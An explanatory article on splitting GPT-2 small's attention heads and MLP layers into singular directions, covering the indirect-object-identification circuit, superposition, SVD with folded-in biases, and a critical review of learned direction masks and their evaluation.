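# Splitting attention heads and MLP layers into singular directions

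## What would it mean for one attention head or MLP layer to do several jobs?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. In between, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what such networks compute, usually study one head or one MLP layer at a time and try to say what it does, which assumes that it has only one job.

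Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method in linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple matrices. A component's behavior depends on its weight matrices, so researchers have applied SVD to these weights to see whether the simple matrices correspond to separate jobs, or subfunctions. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, but researchers already know a good deal about its internals.

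### How a component reads and writes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of a transformer's insides. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Each component then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector equals the starting embeddings plus everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

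Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure how much any single head contributed to the logit of "Mary". It also follows that individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. One could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with the same behaviour. If the stream holds anything a person could name, such as "this token is a repeated name", researchers should look for it along a direction in the space rather than in a single coordinate. They call such a meaningful direction, or small group of directions, a feature.

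GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer. Heads are named by layer and position, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

A head's work has two halves: choosing which positions to look at, and writing something that depends on what is there. Write $x_i$ for the stream (a row of 768 numbers) at the position the head is updating, and $x_j$ for the stream at that position or an earlier one. The head has a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, each 768 by 64, and it gives position $j$ the score

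$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^\top \, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{64}}$$

A softmax function then turns these scores into positive attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the head's QK matrix, and it alone decides which tokens the head attends to. What the head writes depends on a value matrix $W_V$ (768 by 64) and an output matrix $W_O$ (64 by 768):

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \, x_j \, W_V W_O$$

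The product $W_V W_O$ is the OV matrix. Both products are 768 by 768, but everything in them passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, so each has rank at most 64. An OV matrix can respond to no more than 64 independent directions of the stream and can write along no more than 64. (The formulas leave out the bias terms, and also the normalisation step that GPT-2 applies before a component reads.)

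An MLP layer computes $f(xW_{in})W_{out}$ at each position. The matrix $W_{in}$ maps the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, the nonlinear function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to 768 numbers. Each neuron reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction. A layer with 3,072 neurons probably does more than one job, but it is hard to say which combinations of neurons make up each job. It is less clear whether an attention head does several jobs at all.

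### A circuit made of whole heads

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, the circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model can do this by finding the names in the sentence, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. On 100,000 prompts made from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean gap between the two logits was 3.56.

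To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues disabled heads and measured how that gap changed. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over prompts that have the same template but contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is repeated.

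Their second tool, path patching, is more selective because it tests one head's direct effect on a chosen destination, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. They run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a three-name prompt, then replace the head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along the direct paths to the destination, holding all other heads fixed. If the logit gap falls, that connection matters. Working backwards from the logits this way, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes.

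| Class | Heads | Role on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and more loosely 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and more loosely 5.8, 5.9 | Signal the same repetition with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer later heads away from "John" |
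| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying when the name-movers are gone |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The name-movers are so called because of a test on the OV matrix, which multiplies the stream at a name's position by that matrix and then by the unembedding, and checks whether the same name is among the top five tokens. It is in more than 95% of cases for the three name-movers, compared with fewer than 20% for an average head.

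The 26 heads keep 87% of the logit gap when every other head is ablated. That is a strong result, but the account is incomplete. Ablating all three name-movers reduces the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences of up to 3.09 logits, which is most of the original gap. The account also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task once all of them after the first are removed.

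### The assumption that a component is a unit

Mean ablation and path patching treat a head as a single unit that a circuit either includes or leaves out. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) dispute the assumption, which they attribute to methods that probe, patch or ablate entire components, that functions follow component boundaries. Wang and colleagues knew that heads were coarse units, and they note that earlier research on vision models had built circuits from features instead.

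Their own data cast doubt on the assumption. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where that name first occurs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. With random names in the same positions, the logit gap fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, meaning the model now preferred "John". Reversing both signals gave −3.16. The formula $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$ fits all the results fairly well, where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. Because the two effects roughly add, they look very much like two jobs. However, the experiment patched all four heads together, so it doesn't show whether each head sends both signals or different heads send different ones.

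Induction heads are also hard to assign a single job. Researchers first described them as heads that continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit, the same heads instead supply a pointer to the first "John".

Both examples come from a single task, which limits what they can show. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) criticises circuit-finding in general for studying a component only on the narrow set of inputs that go with one behaviour, when the component may do something else on other inputs. For example, a head that moves names and also completes web addresses will seem only to move names if every prompt is about Mary and John.

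Studies that look at wider ranges of text do find heads with several jobs. *Successor Heads* (2023) examined a head that promotes the next item in a sequence, and found that it also promotes acronyms of words in the context and copies earlier tokens. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they inspected the ten features the head contributes to most. The ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

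That percentage comes from people reading lists of features and judging whether they belong together, and Kissane and colleagues concede that they may have missed a pattern that unites some of the features. So they checked one head without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 seemed to copy digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and to fill in the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They wrote test prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. The same head appears in the table above as a backup name-mover.

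Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* examines a head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also attends from the second piece of a split word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year such as 1776 to the leading 1. Its query, key and output vectors fall into three separate clusters, one per behaviour. The researchers picked this head because it was so clean, which makes it weak evidence of how common the pattern is. They have also not yet run a stricter test they propose, which is to build three heads that do one job each and show that together they reproduce the original.

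Whether a head has one job or several depends partly on how we describe it. Luger and colleagues studied a second head, which earlier work had tied to answering multiple-choice questions. It did many other things on ordinary text, but its OV matrix always copied whatever the head attended to, and its QK matrix always matched "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce such content". Their best guess is that the head has one general job, though they are not fully convinced. Digit copying and name copying in head 10.2 might likewise both be described as one job, copying. That description fits less well for web-address characters that never occurred in the prompt.

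*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them together, so the experiment shows that the head is important but not what it does.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, suggests that circuits in broadly trained models are more complicated because the same parts must serve many tasks. Adhikari trained very small models on only a symbolic version of IOI, and one layer with two heads solved it perfectly. The first head mostly wrote the sum of the two names' directions, and the second mostly wrote the right name's direction minus the wrong name's, so the wrong name roughly cancelled. A model with a single head got stuck at even odds between the names. The suggestion is plausible, but the comparison is loose because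 the small models saw only six names and 60 possible sequences, while GPT-2 small had to learn English.

### Superposition

The general explanation for shared parts is superposition, in which a network stores more features or functions than it has dimensions or components, so that they overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds three features, A, B and C, as unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of any two is −0.5. When only A is present, reading along A gives 1 and reading along B or C gives −0.5, and a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes the two false readings. When A and B occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore introduces little error as long as features rarely occur together. Elhage and other researchers found the same tradeoff in toy networks in 2022. As *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) summarises the result,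 a network can store more features when they are sparser, but storing more creates noise that a nonlinearity has to filter out.

GPT-2 small's twelve MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons, or 48 for every dimension of the residual stream they share. This creates pressure to use those dimensions efficiently.

A head can do several jobs without superposition, though. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing a head with a neuron. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need other neurons to distinguish them. A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 independent directions, so it can use some for one job and others for another, and later components can distinguish the two. (A function may also be spread over several heads, which splitting a single head cannot fix.) If heads do keep their jobs on separate directions, it should be possible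 to recover those directions from the weights.

### Singular value decomposition

SVD is the obvious candidate. It writes any matrix $M$ as

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $v_k$. The numbers $\sigma_k$, called singular values, are never negative and by convention are listed from largest to smallest. Each term is a matrix of rank 1. When a stream vector $x$ passes through $M$, the $k$-th term takes the dot product of $x$ with $u_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and outputs $v_k$ scaled by the result. A singular direction is one such term, consisting of an input vector $u_k$, an output vector $v_k$, and a strength $\sigma_k$.

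Take a toy head whose stream has two dimensions. Its first job is to copy the name "Mary". It reads "the attended token is Mary" along $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and writes "predict Mary" along $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, with strength 3. Its second job has nothing to do with names: it reads "the attended token is an opening bracket" along $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and writes "predict a closing bracket" along $v_2 = (0.6, -0.8)$, with strength 1. The head's OV matrix is the sum of the two:

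$$3\,u_1 v_1^\top + 1\,u_2 v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.92 & 0.44 \\ 1.56 & 1.92 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two jobs aren't apparent from those four numbers, but SVD recovers them, with strengths 3 and 1 and the original directions (up to a simultaneous change of sign in $u_k$ and $v_k$). The matrix maps $u_1$ to $(2.4, 1.8)$, which is $3v_1$, and maps $u_2$ to $v_2$.

A direction's importance depends on the input as well as on its singular value. If the singular values are 3 and 1, and the attended position holds 1 unit of $u_1$ and 4 units of $u_2$, the head writes 3 units of $v_1$ and 4 of $v_2$, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes more. Ahmad and colleagues therefore use the model's behaviour on a task to learn a mask value between 0 and 1 for each direction, which sets how much of it to keep.

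The example is also easy for SVD to separate, because the jobs read from perpendicular directions, write to perpendicular directions and differ in strength, and each job needs only a single direction. A real name-mover head copies many different names, which may well take many directions. Only experiments on trained heads can show whether they come close to this simple case.

In a QK matrix, both vectors of a singular direction read from the input, $u_k$ at the current position and $v_k$ at the other position. The direction adds $\sigma_k (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the attention score before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, so it raises attention when the current position has a certain property and the other position has a matching one.

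Although the model stores the query and key matrices separately, it makes more sense to decompose their product, because the attention score depends only on the product and many pairs of matrices have the same one. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $R$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q R$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (R^{-1})^\top$ leaves the head's attention unchanged on every input. Suppose a head has two dimensions, with 1 and 1 on the diagonal of its query matrix and 3 and 1 on the diagonal of its key matrix. Changing these to 1 and 5 for the queries and 3 and 0.2 for the keys leaves the product's diagonal at 3 and 1. But SVD of the query matrix alone gives two equally strong directions before the change, and a second direction five times as strong as the first after it. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one can describe attention without mentioning queries or keys at all; models use the separate factors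 because multiplying by the full product would be very inefficient. The same freedom exists between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so it makes sense to decompose their product too.

No single matrix represents a whole MLP layer, because the nonlinear function $f$ sits between $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$, so one has to decompose the two matrices separately. A singular direction of $W_{in}$ reads from the residual stream and writes a pattern across the 3,072 neurons, and $f$ then changes each neuron's value separately before $W_{out}$ reads the result.

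## How is a component split into singular directions, and how are the useful ones found?

Each QK matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 singular directions, and their singular values alone don't show which directions matter for a given task. Ahmad and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) therefore find the useful directions in two stages. They first split every weight matrix by SVD, which requires no text. They then run the model on prompts for one task and learn a mask value for each direction, keeping the model's 124 million weights fixed. They learn separate mask values for each task but use the same directions.

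### Folding the biases into the matrices

The earlier formulas left out the biases, which are constant vectors that a component adds regardless of its input. With biases included, a query in GPT-2 is $x_i W_Q + b_Q$ and a key is $x_j W_K + b_K$. Values, head outputs and both halves of an MLP layer have biases too. SVD of the weights alone would miss the biases, so the singular directions would not add up to the component's full computation.

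The solution is to put a 1 in front of the stream vector and to add the bias to the weight matrix as an extra top row. The longer vector $[1, x]$ has 769 numbers, and multiplying it by the taller matrix gives $xW + b$ in one step. (Here $x$ means the stream vector after normalisation.) A head's attention score, before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, is then

$$[1, x_i]\begin{pmatrix} b_Q \\ W_Q \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b_K \\ W_K \end{pmatrix}^{\top}[1, x_j]^\top$$

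Multiplying the two middle matrices gives the augmented QK matrix, which is 769 by 769:

$$W^{QK}_{aug} = \begin{pmatrix} b_Q b_K^\top & b_Q W_K^\top \\ W_Q b_K^\top & W_Q W_K^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right block is the ordinary QK matrix. The top right block adds a score that depends only on the attended token, so it makes the head favour some tokens regardless of the token at the current position. The two blocks on the left add the same amount to the score of every attended position, which doesn't change the softmax output, so they don't affect where the head attends.

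For the OV matrix, it helps that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Averaging $x_j W_V + b_V$ over the attended positions gives the weighted average of the stream vectors times $W_V$, plus exactly one $b_V$. The value bias can therefore go into the top row along with the output bias. The two MLP matrices are simpler, since each has one bias of its own:

$$W^{OV}_{aug} = \begin{pmatrix} b_V W_O + b'_O \\ W_V W_O \end{pmatrix} \qquad W^{in}_{aug} = \begin{pmatrix} b_{in} \\ W_{in} \end{pmatrix} \qquad W^{out}_{aug} = \begin{pmatrix} b_{out} \\ W_{out} \end{pmatrix}$$

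Here $b'_O$ is the head's share of the output bias, because GPT-2 has only one output bias for all 12 heads in a layer.

SVD of these matrices gives 64 non-zero directions for each QK matrix, as before, and 65 for each OV matrix. The additional OV direction must come from the output bias, because the term $b_V W_O$ is already a combination of the 64 rows of $W_O$. The MLP matrices have no narrow bottleneck, so the input matrix has 769 directions and the output matrix 768. Ahmad and colleagues discard every direction whose singular value is practically zero, and find that this changes the model's predictions negligibly.

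Adding the biases makes the singular directions somewhat arbitrary. The reason for decomposing the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ was that two heads with identical attention should get identical directions, but the augmented matrix doesn't guarantee this. Changing the key bias $b_K$ never changes where a head attends, but it changes the matrix and therefore the singular directions. The choice of 1 as the entry in front of the stream vector is also arbitrary.Yet replacing it with 10 and dividing the bias row by 10 would leave the computation the same but give a different SVD. How much this matters in GPT-2 depends on how large the biases are compared with the weights.

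### Learning a mask value for each direction

The method multiplies each singular value by the direction's mask value, $m_k$. With $\hat{x}$ for the vector $[1, x]$, a masked attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_k m_k \, \sigma_k \, (\hat{x}_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

At $m_k = 1$ the direction works as it does in the original model, and at $m_k = 0$ it contributes nothing to the score. The researchers choose all the mask values together by minimising

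$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_M) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where $p$ is the full model's probability distribution over the next token and $p_M$ is the masked model's.

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the full model's. It is the sum over all tokens of $p \log(p / p_M)$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the masked model gives them 0.5 each, the KL divergence is 0.19 (with natural logarithms).

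The target is the full model's prediction, including its mistakes, which fits the aim of explaining the model's behavior rather than improving it. If GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one, a faithful masked model should do the same.

The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the mask values, so it grows with every direction the masks keep. Lowering a mask value reduces the penalty at the same rate however small the value already is, so many values end up at or very near zero. A penalty on the squares would weaken as the values shrank and would tend to leave many of them small but nonzero.

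Ahmad and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00015. As the formula is written, a direction is worth keeping in full only if removing it would raise the KL divergence by more than 0.00015. A larger $\lambda$ would prune more directions and follow the model less closely. The number of directions that remain therefore depends partly on this choice, and they list only one value.

The penalty also discourages duplication, because it is lower when only one of two directions with the same information is kept. A mask value near zero therefore doesn't show that a direction does nothing. On greater-than prompts, for instance, one direction in head 9.1 gives its highest attention score to the relevant year token 91% of the time, yet its mask value is about 0.00003. Other directions in the head also give their highest scores to that token.

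Training proceeds in batches of 64 prompts. For each batch, the researchers run the masked model, compare its predictions with the full model's, and adjust the mask values by gradient descent. Every component in the masked model reads a stream that earlier masked components have already changed, so errors can build up from layer to layer, and the masks have to allow for this. Training stops once the loss on separate validation prompts levels off. For IOI there were 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, and the work ran on a single graphics card. (The preprint gives 15 passes through the training data in its list of settings but a maximum of 150 in the text.)

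### Replacing a direction's input instead of deleting it

Setting a single direction's output to zero could cause the same problem that Wang and colleagues had when they zeroed whole heads. Suppose an OV direction writes about 4 units of some vector on every prompt, whatever names it contains. This output doesn't help distinguish Mary from John, but later layers were trained with it always present, so removing it could disrupt computations that do matter.

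For the OV and MLP matrices, the method therefore replaces what a masked direction reads. The researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted one, which has the same form but different task information, such as other names. They run the full model on the corrupted prompt, store what each component received, and feed that to the masked part of each direction:

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \big( m_k \,(z \cdot u_k) + (1 - m_k)(z' \cdot u_k) \big)\, v_k$$

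For an OV matrix, $z$ is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors (with its leading 1) on the real prompt, and $z'$ is the same average on the corrupted prompt. A mask value of 0.5 mixes the two equally.

The toy head from the previous section shows how masking a direction differs from setting it to zero. On the real prompt, the head reads 1 unit of its name direction $u_1$ and 4 units of its bracket direction $u_2$, and writes $3v_1 + 4v_2$. On the corrupted prompt, another name replaces Mary, so the head reads 0 units of $u_1$ but still 4 of $u_2$. Masking the bracket direction changes nothing, because the head writes $4v_2$ along it on both prompts. Masking the name direction removes $3v_1$ and, with it, the prediction of "Mary". If masking meant setting to zero, removing the bracket direction would delete $4v_2$, a bigger change than removing the name direction, even though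 brackets are irrelevant to the task.

The pruned OV and MLP directions still write whatever they would write on the corrupted prompt, which presumably supplies much of the grammar and the general expectation that a name comes next. The masks pick out the directions that carry the difference between the two prompts, so even a direction that GPT-2 needs in order to write English at all can have a mask value of 0 if it behaves the same way on both. Because the pruned directions are still running, the remaining ones can't be expected to work as a smaller model on their own.

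The published algorithm treats QK matrices differently. It uses no corrupted input when computing attention scores, so masking a QK direction removes it from the score. This is reasonable because a QK direction multiplies a value read at one position by a value read at another, so a corrupted version would need substitutes for both. Deleting a QK direction is also less drastic than deleting an OV direction, because the attention weights still add up to 1. A head with no QK directions would attend equally to all the positions available to it and still write something, whereas a head whose OV directions were all removed without replacement would write nothing.

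Zero is still not a neutral value for an attention score. Some QK directions draw attention to the first token of any prompt. Such a direction carries no information about names, but deleting it would send that attention elsewhere and change what the head writes. This may be why the first QK direction of head 9.6, which draws attention to the first token, keeps a mask value of 0.53 on IOI. A high mask value in a QK matrix could therefore mean that a direction maintains the usual attention pattern, whereas in an OV matrix it should mean that the direction carries information specific to the prompt.

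### How closely the masked model follows the full one

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on IOI and two other tasks. One used greater-than prompts, such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 14. The other used gendered-pronoun prompts, such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he".

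| Task | Directions pruned | KL divergence | Accuracy (masked / full) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.32% | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.07 / 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| Greater-than | 95.21% | 0.23 ± 0.03 | not given | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| Gendered pronouns | 96.81% | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.04 / 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |

A direction counts as pruned if its mask value is 0.01 or less. Accuracy is the share of test prompts that the model completes correctly. The full model scores 0.79 on IOI, although in Wang and colleagues' tests it almost always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy here probably requires the right name to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, which is harder. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models have the same top token. If it measured agreement with the right answer,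 it would equal the masked model's accuracy, but on IOI it is higher.

The IOI reconstruction is respectable but far from perfect. Its average KL divergence of 0.21 is slightly higher than in the earlier example, where a clear preference for one name became an even split. The average may combine many small changes with a few large ones. Accuracy falls from 0.79 to 0.70, but the top token changes on a larger share of prompts, 23%. The full model must already have been wrong on some of these prompts, and the masked model may have got some of those right.

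Masking works best on gendered pronouns. The masked model keeps fewer than 4% of the directions and loses only two points of accuracy, although its top token still differs from the full model's on 14% of prompts.

On greater-than prompts, the masked and full models choose the same top token only a third of the time. This may not reflect a large change in the model. If the starting year is 1314, any ending from 15 to 99 is correct, so the full model can spread its probability over many tokens, and a small disturbance can change which one ranks first. The KL divergence is 0.23, about the same as for IOI. But neither measure tests whether the masked model still prefers later years to earlier ones, as the task requires. Adding up the probability it gives to endings above 14 and comparing that with the full model's total would test this. Without such a comparison, the claim that researchers can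 prune 95% of directions "with minimal impact on performance" has little support on this task.

The ± figures probably describe variation between batches of test prompts. If a model has a true accuracy of 0.79, its score on batches of 64 prompts will vary by about 0.05 from chance alone, which matches the spread in the table. If so, they don't measure whether a second training run would keep the same directions, which matters a lot if the aim is to say what those directions do.

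### How many directions remain

The small percentages still represent many singular directions because GPT-2 small has so many in total. Each of its 144 heads has one QK and one OV matrix, and each of its 12 MLP layers has an input and an output matrix.

| Matrix | Number in the model | Non-zero directions in each | Total non-zero | Total including zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 144 | 64 | 9,216 | 110,736 |
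| OV | 144 | 65 | 9,360 | 110,592 |
| MLP input | 12 | 769 | 9,228 | 9,228 |
| MLP output | 12 | 768 | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| All | 312 | | 37,020 | 239,772 |

Pruning 91.32% of 37,020 directions leaves about 3,210 for IOI. The same sum gives about 1,770 for greater-than and 1,180 for gendered pronouns.

Ahmad and colleagues also report higher percentages, which they call full sparsity: 98.66% for IOI, 99.26% for greater-than and 99.51% for gendered pronouns. Their definition mentions only OV matrices, but the percentages exactly match the share of directions not kept out of the 239,772 in the last column. For IOI, the 3,210 directions kept are 1.34% of that total, which leaves 98.66%.

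That larger total includes 202,752 directions whose singular value is zero. They exist only because a head's 64-dimensional bottleneck sits inside a matrix with hundreds of rows and columns, and they have no effect even in the original model. Counting them would make GPT-2 small 84.6% sparse before any pruning, so only the lower percentages measure the sparsity that comes from the masks.

The masks activate an average of about 268 directions in each of the 12 layers for IOI, 148 for greater-than and 98 for gendered pronouns. These averages are much higher than the "only a handful of directions per layer" that the researchers describe. Their phrase fits individual matrices better, where the averages are roughly ten, six and four. The averages also don't show the variation between heads, since the masks for IOI are close to zero across many heads and higher in the heads that Wang and colleagues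 identified.

The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 3,354 QK and OV directions, slightly more than the 3,210 or so that the masks keep in the whole model. The two circuits aren't equivalent, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact and measured the gap between two logits instead of the KL divergence. The masks divide the IOI circuit more finely, but the comparison suggests that they don't make it small. A person who wanted to understand all of it would have to explain every direction the masks keep.

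### Are singular directions better than any others?

Pruning most of the directions with moderate loss shows that a task uses a limited part of each matrix. To show that singular directions are the right pieces to divide the matrix into, researchers also need to compare them with other ways of dividing it.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks reach a substantially lower KL divergence than either keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping a random selection. They refer to an appendix for the numbers, but none of the tables or figures in the preprint's appendix covers either comparison, so readers can't judge how large the advantage is or how many directions each alternative kept.

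The claim that learned masks do better is plausible, because they are tuned on a thousand prompts, while choosing directions at random or by the size of their singular values uses no information about the task. A large singular value alone doesn't show that a direction matters. In head 11.7, for example, the strongest OV direction has a singular value of 22 and promotes words such as "herself", but it receives almost the same input on "he" prompts as on "she" prompts, and its mask value is close to zero. A random selection will miss most of the directions that matter. But both alternatives also consist of singular directions, so beating them shows only that learning helps to choose among singular directions.

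The missing control is to learn masks in a randomly rotated basis. SVD is only one of infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts. For an OV matrix, one can take any 65 by 65 rotation matrix $R$ and write

$$U \Sigma V^\top = (U \Sigma R)(V R)^\top = \sum_k a_k b_k^\top$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the columns of $U\Sigma R$ and $VR$. There are still 65 parts, and they still add up to exactly the same matrix. Each new part is a blend of the old ones. One could then train masks on these parts with the same prompts, corrupted inputs and penalty, and compare the KL divergence at an equal number of parts kept.

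In the toy head, a rotation by 45 degrees produces these two parts:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3u_1 + u_2)(v_1 + v_2)^\top \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(3u_1 - u_2)(v_1 - v_2)^\top$$

They add up to $3u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top$, but each one mixes copying "Mary" with closing brackets, so no choice of mask values can keep the first job in full and remove the second. Singular directions would do much better in this comparison. If a real head's jobs lay along other directions, or spread over dozens of them, a rotated basis might do nearly as well, and the masks would then be evidence about compression more than about separate jobs.

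SVD could clearly outperform a random basis even if its directions meant nothing, because it concentrates as much of a matrix's overall size as possible in its first few parts and so may compress the matrix better. A stricter control would rotate only among directions with similar singular values. This would barely change how the size is distributed, but it would mix together any separate functions those directions have.

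Agreement with the known IOI circuit also doesn't show that singular directions are better than a rotated basis. Averaged over a head's QK directions, the learned mask values are highest for the name-movers, negative name-movers and backup name-movers, which Ahmad and colleagues take as support for the method. This shows that the masks find the right heads, but a mask in a rotated basis would probably find the same ones, because a head's importance to the task doesn't depend on how we divide its matrix.

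Other studies share this gap. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, which examines when singular vectors and features should coincide, notes that several studies had inferred features from singular vectors without a sound justification. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match interpretable, causally relevant subroutines. They also note that their masks can only strengthen or weaken fixed singular vectors, and suggest letting training adjust the vectors slightly. This would also test the assumption, because if the KL divergence fell sharply as the vectors moved away from their SVD directions, the model would seem to divide its computation along other directions, with the singular directions only a convenient starting point for finding them.

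## What do the directions inside individual attention heads do?

The masks show which singular directions a task relies on, but not what each direction contributes. To study this, Ahmad and colleagues label individual QK directions in six attention heads of GPT-2 small, based on which tokens get high and low scores. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name-movers of the IOI circuit, which attend to the correct name and copy it. Heads 9.1, 6.9 and 5.5 matter for greater-than prompts. S1 is the direction with the largest singular value in a head, and S64 is the one with the smallest.

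### Reading a single QK direction

When position $i$ scores position $j$, direction $k$ contributes

$$\sigma_k \, (\hat{x}_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot \hat{x}_j)$$

The first dot product depends only on the current token, so it is the same for every token the head could attend to. It sets how strongly the direction counts and with which sign. The second dot product determines how the attended tokens rank. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 2, the first dot product is 3, and the second is 0.5 for "Mary" and −0.5 for "gave". The direction then adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and subtracts 3 from the score of "gave". If the first dot product were −3 instead, the ranking would reverse.

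The sign of either dot product means nothing by itself. Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that replacing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ with their negatives leaves the product unchanged. A direction can "pick out names" only in combination with a certain kind of current token.

The softmax makes the absolute level of the scores irrelevant too, so scores of 3 and −3 have the same effect as 6 and 0. For this reason *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* works with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the mean score of the others:

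$$\tilde{\ell}_j = \ell_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \ell_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Any token that gets more than an equal share of the attention has a positive value. The quantity also splits into one contribution per singular direction, because one can replace $\hat{x}_j$ in the first formula with its difference from the average of the other tokens.

The head divides every score by 8 before the softmax, so if one token's raw score is 8 higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times as much attention. One token out of 15 gets half of the head's attention, with the other 14 sharing the rest equally, when its raw score is about 21 higher than each of theirs.

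### Head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues describe these directions in the three name-movers:

| Head | Direction | Higher scores | Lower scores | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | S1 | First token | All other tokens | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | S7 | Names and other entities | Actions | 0.64 |
| 9.6 | S28 | Names, especially first mentions | Function words | 0.97 |
| 9.9 | S1, S7 | First token | All other tokens | not given |
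| 9.9 | S16 | First mentions of names | Second mentions | not given |
| 9.9 | S51 | Names early in the prompt | Repeated names | not given |
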